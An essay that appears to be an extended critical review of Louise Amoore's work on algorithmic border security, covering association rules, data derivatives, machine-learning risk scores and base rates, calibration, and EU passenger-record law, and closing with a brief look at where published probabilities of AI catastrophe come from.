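Association rules come from retail. In 1992 Rakesh Agrawal, a researcher at IBM, suggested over lunch to a senior executive of the British retailer Marks & Spencer that the company use its daily sales records to make business decisions. Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami then published *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (1993), which presents an algorithm for finding items that customers buy together in a large set of transactions. Amoore, in *Algorithmic War* (2009), traces the method's move from retail to border security. By 2004 Agrawal's team was presenting it as a contribution to homeland security, and IBM later held software contracts for border trials in Britain.

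A shop can put mustard next to sausages because people who buy sausages also tend to buy mustard, without knowing why they do. Similarly, a rule that links cash payments with a flight route does not imply that paying in cash makes anyone dangerous. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security wrote in a survey of the department's data mining that association "does not imply a direct causal connection".

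Amoore sees the lack of a cause as part of what makes these systems distinctive, but it doesn't separate them from probability, because an estimate based on frequencies doesn't require a cause either. An insurer that sees that drivers under 25 have more accidents can charge them more, whether the reason is inexperience, recklessness or driving late at night.

### The data derivative

Amoore calls the resulting flag or score a "data derivative", by analogy with finance. A financial derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat, and people can trade it without owning any wheat. Amoore quotes the economists Dick Bryan and Michael Rafferty, who say that derivatives break an asset into attributes that people can trade separately. In her account, the border system also breaks a traveler's record into attributes, such as payment method, route and length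 of stay. It combines these according to rules developed from other people's journeys, and produces a flag that officials can share and act on without knowing much about the traveler. She describes the flag as "indifferent" to the underlying data and to the life the data came from.

Ordinary privacy rules may offer little protection. A dispute between Europe and the United States reduced the number of passenger data fields from 34 to 19, and Canada's privacy commissioner had meal choices removed because they can reveal a person's culture. Amoore thinks both measures missed the point, because the authorities can discard the records and keep the rule. An official at the UK Border Agency told her that collecting more data "just makes the stack bigger" and that the agency was throwing away the straw. In *Security and the claim to privacy* (2014), Amoore adds that removing names from a database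 after six months changes little, because each journey remains available as material for new rules, which can lead officers to stop someone else.

The claim that the flag is indifferent to the data is less convincing. The value of a financial derivative depends on the underlying asset, even if its owners never look at it. Amoore's own example is the trade in contracts based on American home loans. She notes that rising foreclosures in 2006 should have been a warning. Investors ignored the homeowners, but the contracts lost much of their value when the homeowners stopped paying. A border flag also depends on the underlying record. It might not have appeared if a passenger had paid by card instead of cash, even though officials may not care why he used cash. The two cases differ in that the investors eventually lost money through their own inattention, while a wrong flag mostly harms the traveler.

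### A norm that moves

Following the French philosopher Michel Foucault, Amoore contrasts these rules with an older way of governing populations, in which authorities define what is normal and try to make people conform to it. In e-Borders, what is normal depends on the circumstances. A journey with several stops at seaports, paid for in cash, looks odd but is ordinary for a contract seaman on his way home. An experienced customs officer can notice this by scanning pages of travel data, and an e-Borders official said the aim was "to automate that kind of intuition". The programme's deputy director said an anomaly would be self-evident only on a particular day and at a particular moment.

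Travelers who aren't stopped also help define the norm. A European official told Amoore that passenger data show whether someone reaches the risk level and, if he doesn't, how normal people travel.

The team also uses mistakes to revise the rules. One rule flagged passengers if a third party had bought them a one-way ticket less than five days before the flight. It produced clusters of false positives (flags on harmless people) around ski routes, because insurance companies tend to buy such tickets to fly injured skiers home. The team added flight routes to the rule so that it would no longer flag these passengers. Amoore concludes that false alarms "can never be errors in the terms of the derivative", because the team uses them to improve the rule.

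Amoore draws on the historian Lorraine Daston's distinction between precision and accuracy. A watch that shows hundredths of a second but runs ten minutes slow is precise without being accurate. Amoore says that for border systems, how accurately the data describe the world matters less than whether the team can make the rules more precise. One designer said he wanted the right amount of data for "a good enough decision" and was happy to throw away anything that did not help.

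The ski example seems to me to show that the team did care whether its flags matched the world. Otherwise, it would have had no reason to change the rule.

The new rule contains only one more item, but to correct the old rule somebody had to find the cause, which was that insurers were bringing injured people home. The correction also raised "precision" as data scientists use the word, meaning the share of flagged cases that are right, which is different from Daston's sense.

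Amoore's point is more convincing from the traveler's perspective. Officers questioned a skier with a broken leg, who gained nothing from the later correction. For him the flag was a mistake, even though the team could count his case as useful information.

### Who makes the decision?

Amoore also argues that the flag takes responsibility away from the person who acts on it. She follows the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who held that merely applying a rule is not making a decision, because a decision has to go beyond what one already knows. By this standard, a border guard who reads the answer off a screen has decided nothing, and an automated gate removes the guard altogether. People used judgment when they chose which items to link, but their doubts and prejudices disappear behind what Amoore calls the "glossy technoscientific gleam" of the finished product. She asks whether a flagged traveler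 could ever reply, "it is me but that is not why I am here".

Derrida's standard is so demanding that a judge who applies a clear law to a clear case would not be making a decision, yet we hold judges responsible for their rulings. In some of Amoore's own examples, the rule only requires the officer to ask certain questions, and he still has to judge the answers. To show that officers simply follow the flags, she would need to observe them at work or count how often they let a flagged passenger through, and the paper does neither.

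A more modest version of the argument is stronger. The guard who can talk to the traveler may not know why the flag appeared, and the offline team that knows the rule never meets the traveler. The injured skier could explain himself to the guard, who could let him go, but only the team could prevent the same thing from happening to the next skier. Responsibility has moved to people the traveler cannot question, and in practice nobody may be responsible unless someone has to answer for each stop.

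### Possibility as calculation

Amoore treats possibility as a form of calculation rather than a matter of imagination. She borrows from the philosopher Brian Massumi, who describes digital code as a "numeric way of arraying alternatives". The rules list combinations of items in advance and attach a response to each, and the software then works through them.

Amoore illustrates this with Thomas Pynchon's novel *Gravity's Rainbow*, set in London during the German rocket attacks of the Second World War. Roger Mexico, a statistician, divides a map of the city into 576 squares, and the rockets fall across them as a textbook equation predicts. Tyrone Slothrop, an American lieutenant, maps his sexual encounters, and a rocket later strikes each place he has marked. Amoore says that the data derivative has more in common with Mexico's map, even though a system that claims to spot unknown attackers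 in advance sounds more like Slothrop. Once a customs officer's hunch has become a rule, a computer can apply it without any intuition of its own.

A passage from the book, quoted by the philosopher Robin James in *Possibilist Speculation and Spotify Personas*, complicates this a little. In it, Amoore speaks of "imaginable, if not strictly calculable, possibilities". The two statements are compatible if people imagine the threats and computers search for matches, because nobody then has to calculate how likely the imagined threat is. In *Security and the incalculable*, Amoore (2014) makes a similar division using the mathematician Alan Turing's terms: intuition for reaching towards a possible solution, and ingenuity for arranging the propositions that lead to it.

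Amoore argues that calculation can't capture what she calls potentiality, the open future of a person's life. A list of possible travelers might include the smuggler, the tourist and the returning seaman, but not everything that one passenger may yet do or become, because he doesn't know that himself. She thinks this openness makes life worth living and politics possible, and that border systems threaten it when they treat a few traces of someone's past as a guide to his intentions.

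A reading group on the book's last chapter questioned this distinction. In its notes, *Amoore, 'Politics of Possibility', Chapter 6* (2015), the group asked why potentiality should always exceed the possibilities that a system can list. The participants suspected that Amoore assumes this because she needs a basis for criticism. But her practical objections don't depend on the assumption. If officers detain an innocent person because of how he bought his ticket, he has a reasonable complaint even if his future is entirely predictable.

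### How far beyond probability?

Association-rule mining ranks rules mainly by two measures, support and confidence. Suppose a shop has records of 10,000 purchases. Bread and butter appear together in 500 of them, and 400 of those also include milk. The rule "if bread and butter, then milk" has a support of 4 percent, because 400 of the 10,000 purchases contain all three items. Its confidence is 80 percent, because 400 of the 500 purchases with bread and butter also contain milk.

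Both measures are frequencies, and confidence is an estimate of a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. It has to be compared with the base rate, the share of all purchases that include milk. If 80 percent of all customers buy milk anyway, the rule doesn't help predict who will buy it. Data miners therefore often divide the confidence by the base rate to get the lift. A lift of 1 means that the other items in the rule don't change how likely a customer is to buy milk.

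The same measures apply at a border. In an invented example, 1,000,000 travelers arrive, and officers would be right to refer 500 of them for further checks, a base rate of 0.05 percent. A rule like the one about third-party tickets matches 2,000 travelers, including 40 of those 500. The team then discovers that 1,500 of the matches are harmless passengers on ski routes and excludes them.

| | Original rule | Without the ski routes |
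|---|---|---|
| Travelers who match | 2,000 | 500 |
| Rightly referred | 40 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,960 | 460 |
| Support | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Confidence | 2% | 8% |
| Lift | 40 | 160 |

Even the original rule is much better than choosing people at random, because a traveler who matches it is 40 times as likely as the average traveler to deserve a referral. The correction quadruples the chance that a match is right and spares 1,500 people a pointless check. But the corrected rule still misses 460 of the 500 travelers whom officers should have referred, and 92 percent of its flags are wrong.

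The correction in this example replaces one probability with a better one. Likelihood also affected the decision, because the team stopped flagging people on ski routes when it learned that they were probably harmless. The movable norm also refines a probability, by comparing a passenger with a more specific group. A cash payment may be a sign of risk among all passengers but not among seamen, just as a man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether we count him among smokers or professors.

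Amoore had herself called these methods "probabilistic association rules" in 2009. One question she took from Agrawal's work is what proportion of purchases with bread and butter also include milk, a measure known as confidence. The title of the first chapter of *The Politics of Possibility*, "Probabilities for a World of Possibility", describes the practice better than the book's subtitle does. Her later work is also ambiguous. In *Life Beyond Big Data*, Amoore and Piotukh write that new kinds of data exceed "probabilistic calculation", but also that analysts link some records "probabilistically, through correlations".

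Amoore could reply that she means a particular kind of probability. *Data derivatives* contrasts border rules with insurance, which sorts people into settled categories such as profession, salary or neighborhood. That difference is real, but categories that change every day can still have frequencies. *Security and the claim to privacy* says that conventional security judges the likelihood of a threat from past events, while data analysis can act on "even the least probable elements". Here she conflates how rare a piece of evidence is with how much it proves. Very few passengers on a certain route may pay cash for a one-way ticket, but a large share of those who do may be smugglers.

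The reading group had a similar difficulty with the book's introduction. Participants wondered how a remote possibility differs from an event with a very low probability (*Amoore, 'Politics of Possibility,' Ch. 2*, 2015). They also asked how the Cold War fits in, since governments spent decades preparing for a nuclear attack they could imagine but had never experienced. If that was already a politics of possibility, the change Amoore describes began long before 2001.

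### The judgments behind the numbers

A border system can use frequencies to rank the rules, but people still have to choose which items to look at, what counts as a success and how strong a match has to be. Amoore's argument is most useful when applied to these choices.

A passenger record with 40 items has 9,880 possible combinations of three items, and many more once the different values of each item are counted. A computer can test them all, but some will match past cases by chance, and somebody has to decide which to trust. People also decide where to look. When Blair asked for checks on flights from Pakistan, he made officers more likely to find offenders on those flights, whatever the rate elsewhere.

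A rule's confidence also depends on what the team counts as a correct referral. Suppose 35 of the 40 people in the example were carrying undeclared cigarettes and 5 had invalid visas. The corrected rule would have a confidence of 8 percent for minor offenses, but that figure would not be evidence that the rule can find terrorists. A government might still defend the rule as a measure against terrorism. The same problem affects systems that learn their scores from labeled cases.

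The threshold for action depends on the size of the harm. If a check counts as a loss of 1 and a correct referral as a gain of 30, a check is worthwhile when the chance that it is correct is above 1 in 30, or about 3.3 percent. The original rule is below that threshold at 2 percent, and the corrected rule is above it at 8 percent. If an official is worried about a bomb and values stopping it at 100,000, a check is worthwhile when the chance that the traveler is a bomber is above 1 in 100,000. Search records will rarely show that the chance is lower than that. Even if 1 in 10,000 people who match were bombers, officers who searched 2,000 of them would have about an 82 percent chance of finding none. The official could therefore keep searching without success and still say that the next traveler might be the bomber.

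Attacks are also too rare to provide many past cases. Software for finding association rules usually ignores combinations that occur fewer than a set number of times, so it would miss a pattern that had appeared in only three attackers, but officials can still use it. *Security and the claim to privacy* mentions three men whom data analysis failed to stop: Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up a plane over Detroit the same year, and Faisal Shahzad, who left a car bomb in Times Square in 2010. Their records later contributed to a profile that also fits a great many innocent people, since it covers people with British or American passports or visas who had visited South Asia and returned to the United States within a certain period.

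Amoore's word "possibility" fits here. An analyst can use three cases to guess what the next attacker might look like, but she can't usefully estimate how likely a person who fits the profile is to be one. She could still judge some matches more likely than others, as Knight thought people do without statistics, but she would have no track record to check her judgment against. The search for unknown attackers can also distract from known ones. Amoore points out that Abdulmutallab's name was already on a watchlist, and that the authorities were nevertheless criticized for failing to "join up the dots".

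It is hard to tell from Amoore's work whether e-Borders relied mostly on counted cases or on officers' hunches. Reviewers in academic journals praised the book's evidence, and its publisher quotes Maj Grasten, in *Political Studies Review*, calling it "very empirically rich". The reading group was less satisfied and wished, according to its notes, that Amoore had spent a whole chapter on one particular algorithm. Details of one real rule, including how many people it matched and what the searches found, would answer much of the question.

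The group also criticized the book for saying so little about race in an account of the war on terror. Participants asked whether the system's supposed indifference to persons might hide differences between people that do affect its results. Amoore mentions the British citizen of Pakistani origin in her 2011 paper and, in *Algorithmic War*, British Asian travelers who receive an automated risk score. But she doesn't examine how often the rules flagged people of different origins, which would be the obvious way to test the supposed indifference.

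James makes a related objection in *Aesthetics and Horizon in Possibilist/Post-Probabilist Neoliberalisms*. Amoore says that officials rely on a sense of what "looks out of place" when statistics are insufficient, but people acquire that sense from experience. A customs officer who has spent twenty years stopping one kind of passenger will probably find such passengers suspicious. When the offline team turns his intuition into a rule, the rule repeats the pattern of his earlier stops, even though no one has checked how often he was right.

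## Do machine-learning risk scores bring probability back?

For e-Borders, officials decided by hand which items to link. In machine learning, a computer works out from data how much each item should count. It often gives each person a risk score, which officials compare with a threshold. The score may look like a probability, but whether it is one depends on what the data recorded and whether anyone has compared the scores with later events.

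### From written rules to learned weights

Someone who writes a rule by hand has to know in advance which items matter and where to draw the lines. In supervised learning, the designers instead collect labeled past cases, such as 100,000 travelers whom officers searched, each marked "contraband" or "nothing found". They describe every case by the same features, for example payment method and length of stay. The software scores the cases, compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the weight of each feature to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this many times, then scores new travelers whose labels nobody knows yet.

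One of the simplest models, logistic regression, adds up the weights and converts the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). Suppose training sets the starting value at −4 and the weights at 1 for a cash payment, 1 for a one-way ticket and 2 for payment by a third party. A traveler with none of these features scores 1.8 percent, one with only the cash payment scores 4.7 percent, and one with all three scores 50 percent. A written rule would flag the last traveler and treat the other two alike.

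Training usually pushes these scores towards frequencies. A common method penalizes the model for each case by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Take a group of travelers whose records look the same, 10 percent of whom carry contraband. The average penalty is 0.33 if the model scores all of them at 10 percent, 0.69 if it scores them at 50 percent, and 0.47 if it scores them at 1 percent. It is lowest when the score equals the true share. To this extent machine learning is ordinary statistics, and the word "probability" fits its scores better than it fitted most of the e-Borders rules.

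Deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of calculation, also find their own features. In image recognition, the first layer typically picks out edges, the next finds arrangements of edges, and later layers combine these into parts of objects. No engineer specifies these features, so a particular score can be very hard to explain. But the designers still choose the training cases, the labels and the threshold. Claudia Aradau, a scholar of international politics, and Tobias Blanke, who works on computing in the humanities, make this point in *The (Big) Data-security assemblage* (2015). Intelligence officials had said that mass collection of phone records was harmless because computers, not people, looked at most of the data. Aradau and Blanke reply that people train, tune and evaluate such systems at every stage.

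### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

Security agencies often have no labels, because they are looking for a kind of attacker they haven't met before. They can instead use anomaly detection, which measures how far a case lies from the others. If travelers on a route stay for 14 days on average, with a standard deviation of 4 days, a stay of 34 days stands out because it is five standard deviations above the average. With many features, the software may measure the distance from the nearest cluster of similar travelers, or look for odd patterns in a network of phone calls. In a training document, the US National Security Agency (NSA) suggested looking for someone who uses encryption, or whose language is out of place in the region.

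*Governing others* (Aradau and Blanke 2017) argues that this changes who counts as a suspect. An enemy belongs to an opposing side, and a "risky" person belongs to a group with a bad record, such as young drivers. An anomaly only has to differ from the rest of the data, perhaps in a trivial way. Aradau and Blanke draw on Georges Canguilhem, a historian of medicine, who pointed out that an anomaly in the body is an irregularity but not necessarily a disease.

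An anomaly score measures how rare a behavior is among all travelers, and it can be a valid frequency. Estimating how likely an unusual traveler is to be dangerous also requires knowing how often dangerous people behave unusually. Suppose there are 100 attackers among 100 million travelers, and 1 traveler in 1,000 is as unusual as the one being screened.

| Share of attackers who are this unusual | Attackers among the 100,000 unusual travelers | Chance that an unusual traveler is an attacker |
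|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 on average | 1 in 1,000,000 |

In the last row, attackers are as likely as anyone else to show the anomaly, so it is no evidence of an attack. Nobody knows the values in the first column, and competent attackers will try to make them small.

Ahmad Zaidan's case shows how an unusual pattern can mislead. He was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad when SKYNET, an NSA program that analyzed travel and mobile phone records in Pakistan, flagged him as a likely al-Qaeda courier. The program looked for habits such as frequently swapping SIM cards, traveling with certain people and staying overnight with friends. A reporter who covers militants may well do all of these things. Slides that Edward Snowden leaked labeled Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda and recorded that he worked for Al Jazeera.

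Zaidan later sued the US government, claiming that it had put him on a kill list. The judge dismissed his claim because he could not show a link between SKYNET and such a list. He had only a label and no way to find out what the government had done with it. The judge let another journalist, the US citizen Bilal Abdul Kareem, go ahead with his claim, partly because he said that he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in Syria.

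### What does a score of 10 percent mean?

Scores are calibrated if events happen as often as the scores imply. For example, about 100 of 1,000 travelers with a score of 10 percent should turn out positive. Calibration would entitle an official to multiply a traveler's score by a loss and compare the result with the cost of a search.

Besides being calibrated, a useful system must separate the likely cases from the unlikely ones. If 1 percent of all travelers carry contraband, a system that gives every traveler a score of 1 percent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whom to search. It is also common for a system to rank people well but give them scores that are far too high or too low.

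The way designers handle rare events can inflate risk scores. A model trained on data with 100 attackers among 100 million people can be 99.9999 percent accurate by labelling everyone harmless. Designers therefore often train on an artificial mixture with equal numbers of attackers and harmless people. A score of 90 percent then means odds of 9 to 1 in a population where half the people are attackers. If the real share is 1 in a million, the same evidence implies a probability of about 9 in a million. Designers can correct for this if they know the real base rate, but an officer who sees "90 percent" on a screen can't tell whether they have.

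Customs officers can check the calibration of risk scores every week for contraband, but practically never for terrorism. Suppose a system gives each traveler in a group a score of 1 in 10,000. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the score is too high, officials would have to follow about 30,000 such travelers and find no attackers. They would also need to know that none of the 30,000 was an attacker who had changed his mind or gone undetected. For a score of 1 in a million, they would have to follow about 3 million travelers.

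The detection rate is just as uncertain. If a system detects 9 of 10 known attackers whom its designers kept out of the training data, the best estimate of the rate is 90 percent, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. Even that range holds only if future attackers resemble those ten.

Aradau and Blanke emphasize that these are known limits of the technique. They draw a comparison with Google, whose engineers can work out what common words mean from billions of web pages. Statistical methods tend to ignore rare words, and attackers are like rare words. A model can also overfit, which means it fits its training cases so closely that it performs badly on new ones. More data on ordinary people doesn't help much with either problem, because it adds very little information about how attackers behave.

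### One hundred threats among 100 million passengers

Suppose 100 million passengers fly in a year and 100 of them are real threats. Suppose also that an excellent screening system flags 90 percent of the threats and only 0.1 percent of the harmless passengers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless passengers | about 100,000 | about 99,899,900 | 99,999,900 |

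Of about 100,090 flagged passengers, 90 are threats, or about one in 1,100. Yet one could truthfully describe the system as "90 percent accurate" at finding threats and "99.9 percent accurate" at clearing the innocent. For half of the flags to be correct while the system still catches 90 threats, it could flag only 90 harmless passengers, or fewer than one in a million.

The flag still provides a lot of information. It raises the chance that a passenger is a threat about 900 times, from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,100. If a check takes 15 minutes, checking everyone who is flagged takes about 25,000 hours, a year's work for about 16 officers. That would be worthwhile if it caught 90 attackers. The calculation changes if a flagged passenger can't board or has to spend a night in a cell, because that would happen to 100,000 innocent people a year. It also changes if the 90 percent detection rate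 is a guess.

A second check helps a great deal if it uses new evidence. If it performs as well as the first and its errors are independent, it leaves 81 threats and about 100 harmless passengers flagged, so nearly half of the flags are right. An interview or a bag search might come close to this. A second program that reads the same booking record probably won't, because whatever caused the first program to flag a passenger is likely to affect the second.

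The flag is also much more useful when there was already a reason for suspicion. If an investigator thinks there is a 1 percent chance that someone is planning an attack, a flag of the same quality raises it to about 90 percent. Aradau and Blanke cite a similar point from the computer scientist Edward Felten, a critic of the NSA's data mining. He argued that typical algorithms of this kind help to confirm an analyst's suspicion but are poor at finding new suspects. Officials who talk about finding a needle in a haystack are usually promising to find new suspects.

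Collecting more data can make matters worse. Aradau and Blanke describe a textbook exercise in which an agency follows 1 billion people for 1,000 days and treats any two as suspicious if they stay in the same hotel at the same time on more than one day. Each person spends 1 day in 100 at a hotel and picks one of 100,000 hotels at random, so nobody is plotting anything.

On any given day, the chance that two particular people are both in a hotel is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that they are in the same one is 1 in a billion. The chance that this happens on two particular days is 1 in a billion billion, or 10^−18. But there are about 5 × 10^17 pairs of people and 5 × 10^5 pairs of days, so one should expect

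5 × 10^17 × 5 × 10^5 × 10^−18 = 250,000

suspicious pairs, all of them innocent. If the agency follows the same people for twice as long, the number of pairs of days roughly quadruples, and it gets about a million.

### What the labels record

A machine-learning risk score estimates the probability of whatever its training labels recorded. Since border authorities rarely know who was dangerous, they often use a proxy label, such as whether an officer referred the person for further checks or refused them a visa. The score may then predict how officers behave.

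Suppose 1 percent of the travelers in each of two groups of 10,000 carry contraband. Officers search 2,000 people in the first group and find 20 offenders, then search 500 in the second and find 5. If the model's designers count everyone else as harmless, the recorded rate is 0.2 percent in the first group and 0.05 percent in the second, and a model trained on these records will rate the first group four times as risky. If officers continue to search in the same proportions, the scores will match the new records, so a calibration test against those records won't reveal the error. Among the people searched, the rate is 1 percent in both groups, which is a reliable estimate for each whole group if officers chose whom to search at random. If they chose people who looked suspicious, a reliable estimate requires a separate sample of random searches.

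The British Home Office used a system of this kind, a "streaming" tool that sorted visa applications into high, medium and low risk, with nationality as one of the inputs. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged the tool in court. It argued that the tool discriminated by race and that refusing applicants of one nationality raised that nationality's risk scores, which led to more refusals. The Home Office withdrew the tool in 2020, before the court had ruled. Amoore doubts that removing nationality from such a system is enough, because travel history, family relationships or time spent outside Britain can indicate nationality indirectly. She is right that this can happen, and researchers can test for it by comparing error rates across nationalities, including for people the system rated as low risk.

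A more recent British tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends people for action by immigration officers. According to documents that the Home Office released to the campaign group Privacy International, officials have to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation. Their acceptance of a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that it is right. If designers later used accepted recommendations as labels, they would partly be training the tool on its own output.

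US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a machine-learning model called the Hurricane Score, which rates from 1 to 5 how likely someone in a supervision program is to abscond. Officers consider the score when they decide how closely to monitor the person. Absconding is common and visible enough for the agency to check whether people rated 5 abscond more often than people rated 2. But monitoring affects the outcome. Close monitoring may stop people from absconding, which makes a correct 5 look too high. It may also uncover missed appointments that would otherwise go unrecorded, which makes a mistaken 5 look right. Even so, a score for absconding is much closer to a measured probability than a score for terrorism could be.

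### European passenger records and self-learning systems

A 2016 European Union directive requires airlines to send passenger name records to a special unit in each member state. The unit compares the records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", and an official has to review each automatic match before the unit passes it on. The criteria look much like the e-Borders rules. The European Commission, quoted by the legal website Verfassungsblog (2023), describes them as search criteria drawn from past and current investigations and intelligence, for finding criminals and terrorists whom the police don't know yet.

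The directive says little about how to make the criteria. They must be "targeted, proportionate and specific", and authorities may not base them on race, religion, political opinions, health or several other characteristics. Before the main court ruling, Thönnes (2021) noted a general expectation among researchers and in policy papers that the criteria would come from self-learning algorithms.

In its 2020 review of the directive, the Commission reported that automated processing picked out 0.59 percent of passengers in 2019, and that units passed on 0.11 percent of passengers to other authorities after review. For every 100 million passengers, that is 590,000 matches, of which 110,000 were passed on. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), a comment by the digital-rights network EDRi, puts the share of wrong matches at five in six and attributes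 the figure to the Commission.

One correct match in six is far better than one in 1,100, but the two figures measure different things. The European matches include people already listed in a police database, and they cover serious crimes such as drug trafficking, which are much more common than terrorism. A match also counts as correct if it passes the review, whether or not the person did anything. The figures therefore don't measure how well the pre-determined criteria find unknown terrorists, and they don't cover the people the system missed.

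A Belgian human rights league challenged the directive before the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) left the directive in force but interpreted it narrowly. The Court observed that the screening covers all passengers continuously, whether or not anything suggests they are involved in a crime, and that booking records taken together can reveal people's relationships, finances, diet and health. It ruled that states may process the records of flights within the EU only if they face a terrorist threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". An attack is always possible, so this condition would exclude nothing if a bare possibility satisfied it. A government must therefore have grounds for its fear, although the Court didn't set a minimum probability.

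On machine learning, the Court held that criteria can't be "pre-determined" if a system is "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". This clearly rules out a program that changes its own weights every night in response to the day's searches. It is less clear whether it also rules out a model that data scientists train once, officials examine, and nobody changes afterwards. Verfassungsblog calls the passage ambiguous and reads it as allowing machine learning under very strict conditions. The legal commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads it as aimed at any use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria. The wording fits the more permissive reading better, since the Court objects to changes that no human reviews.

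The Court mainly wanted people to be able to understand and contest a match, which is very hard if nobody can reconstruct why a program produced it. Its rule also makes calibration easier, because officials can apply a fixed set of criteria to millions of passengers and count how often the matches are right. If the criteria change every night, last month's results are for a different system. Fixed criteria get worse, however, as travelers and smugglers change their habits, so somebody has to review them regularly.

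The EU's next large screening system is ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, through which visitors who don't need a visa will have to apply online before they travel. In 2025 the EU scheduled its launch for the last quarter of 2026. The 2018 regulation behind it provides for an algorithm that compares each application with "risk indicators", which combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. A match can't lead to automatic refusal, because an official in a member state has to assess the application individually.

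ETIAS mixes reasoning about probability and possibility more openly than most systems. Several of its indicators start from statistics, such as unusually high rates of overstaying in a group of travelers. Border computers can count overstays, so a rate of 3 percent has a clear meaning. The regulation also allows statistics on refused entries and refused authorizations, which partly reflect officers' earlier suspicions. For security risks, it relies on evidence from member states, which may consist of very few cases. Applicants who are delayed because their record matches an indicator won't necessarily know which kind of evidence was behind it.

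### Statistics or divination?

Amoore thinks machine learning has taken security even further from probability. In *The politics of artificial intelligence*, an interview with Eurozine, she connects this shift with the subject of *The Politics of Possibility*, where methods for finding an "unknown consumer" were turned to finding an "unknown terrorist". Her later writing distinguishes hand-written rules from deep learning more sharply than her work on borders did. She now describes the hand-written rules of the war on terror as part of an older, probabilistic way of governing, and calls deep learning "possibilistic".

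Her main reason is that the designers of a learned system begin with the output they want and work backwards. An immigration department might start with a target for the number of arrivals and adjust the model until its decisions meet the target. Many models can do this equally well, and the department can always choose another or move the threshold. Amoore argues that a political question, such as what a border is for, then becomes a technical one about weights. She also extends her argument about false alarms in e-Borders to learned systems, which she says stay on trial indefinitely.

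Aradau and Blanke provide some support for the claim that many models are good enough. They trained several kinds of model on Chicago police records with 22 features and obtained over 100 different ways of dividing the city into places with and without crime. The best were right more than 85 percent of the time. If one good model flags a street and another clears it, someone who lives there can fairly ask why the police use the first.

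But having many possible models doesn't make a system possibilistic. Statisticians have always had to choose among models that fit their data, and they do so by testing each one on cases that weren't used to fit it. A large enough neural network can fit almost any set of past cases, even with randomly assigned labels, but a network fitted to random labels would do no better than chance on new cases. Amoore leaves out this test when she says that the output can never be a failure.

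Amoore's own examples also depend on frequencies. In 2020 a British court ruled in favor of Ed Bridges, whom South Wales Police had scanned with facial recognition while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest. She cites an expert witness who said that such systems make more errors with women and ethnic minorities, and that changing the threshold can expose some groups to more false matches. These claims about error rates are among the strongest criticisms in her account because the police can check them and would have to answer for the result.

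Aradau goes further in *The signature of security*, comparing big-data surveillance to astrology. A former director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, told a parliamentary inquiry that his staff were not "crystal ball gazers", but Aradau thinks the comparison is apt. Agencies treat people as suspicious for being close to a suspect in a network or for imitating a suspect's habits, such as using encryption. In her view, this resembles the old belief that hidden similarities connect the stars with events on earth, and calculating probabilities only gives the practice a "veneer of rationality". She adds that analysts who accept errors as normal in large data sets no longer treat them as a reason to doubt the method.

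That is hard to reconcile with the paper she wrote with Blanke, which criticizes the same agencies for ignoring what computer scientists know about the limits of probabilistic methods. If the methods were no better than astrology, there would be no need to calculate how many false alarms they produce. The two papers are compatible if astrology describes how officials use the scores and probability describes how the software computes them. Nobody counts the wrong predictions of an astrologer or a poorly supervised data analyst. The comparison does not fit a customs model whose designers check its scores against the results of random searches, even if it runs on the same software as the analyst's.

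Which description fits therefore depends mostly on the outcome being predicted. Overstaying, contraband and missed appointments happen often enough for authorities to calibrate their scores, and where they do so, machine learning has brought probability back. Attacks by unknown terrorists provide almost no positive cases, so a score of 0.8 can only show that a traveler resembles some earlier suspects or differs from most people. Like the fraction that Knight's manufacturer attached to his own judgment, the score has the form of a probability but isn't based on outcomes in a group of similar cases. This difference is hard to see when an agency displays both kinds of score in the same way.

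Even a well-calibrated score may not determine how many people an authority stops. Researchers who observed police in Germany and Switzerland found that departments adjusted the number of alerts to avoid overloading their patrols. Suppose a border unit can check 1,000 passengers a day and sets its threshold to flag the 1,000 highest scores. If everyone's risk fell by 90%, all the scores would fall too, but the same 1,000 people would still rank highest and the unit would still stop them. The scores affect which passengers the unit stops but not how many, which depends on the number of officers. Whoever set the size of the unit may have weighed the threat carefully, or may have thought only that an attack could happen, and we can't tell which from the scores.

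## Where do the stated probabilities of AI catastrophe come from?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the stated probabilities come from individuals' own beliefs, surveys, forecasting tournaments, and calculations that multiply estimates for the separate steps that would lead to disaster. They range from almost 0 to almost 100 percent, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

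### Figures from individuals

Many of the best-known probabilities come from single remarks by prominent people. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". His estimate could include disasters that most people survive, so he isn't necessarily more worried about extinction than Hinton.

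The period a probability covers also matters. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A risk of 10 percent in every decade would add up to about 54 percent by 2100. Someone who says "10 percent by 2100" may therefore be far less worried than Hubinger, unless Hubinger thinks nearly all of the danger lies in the next ten years.

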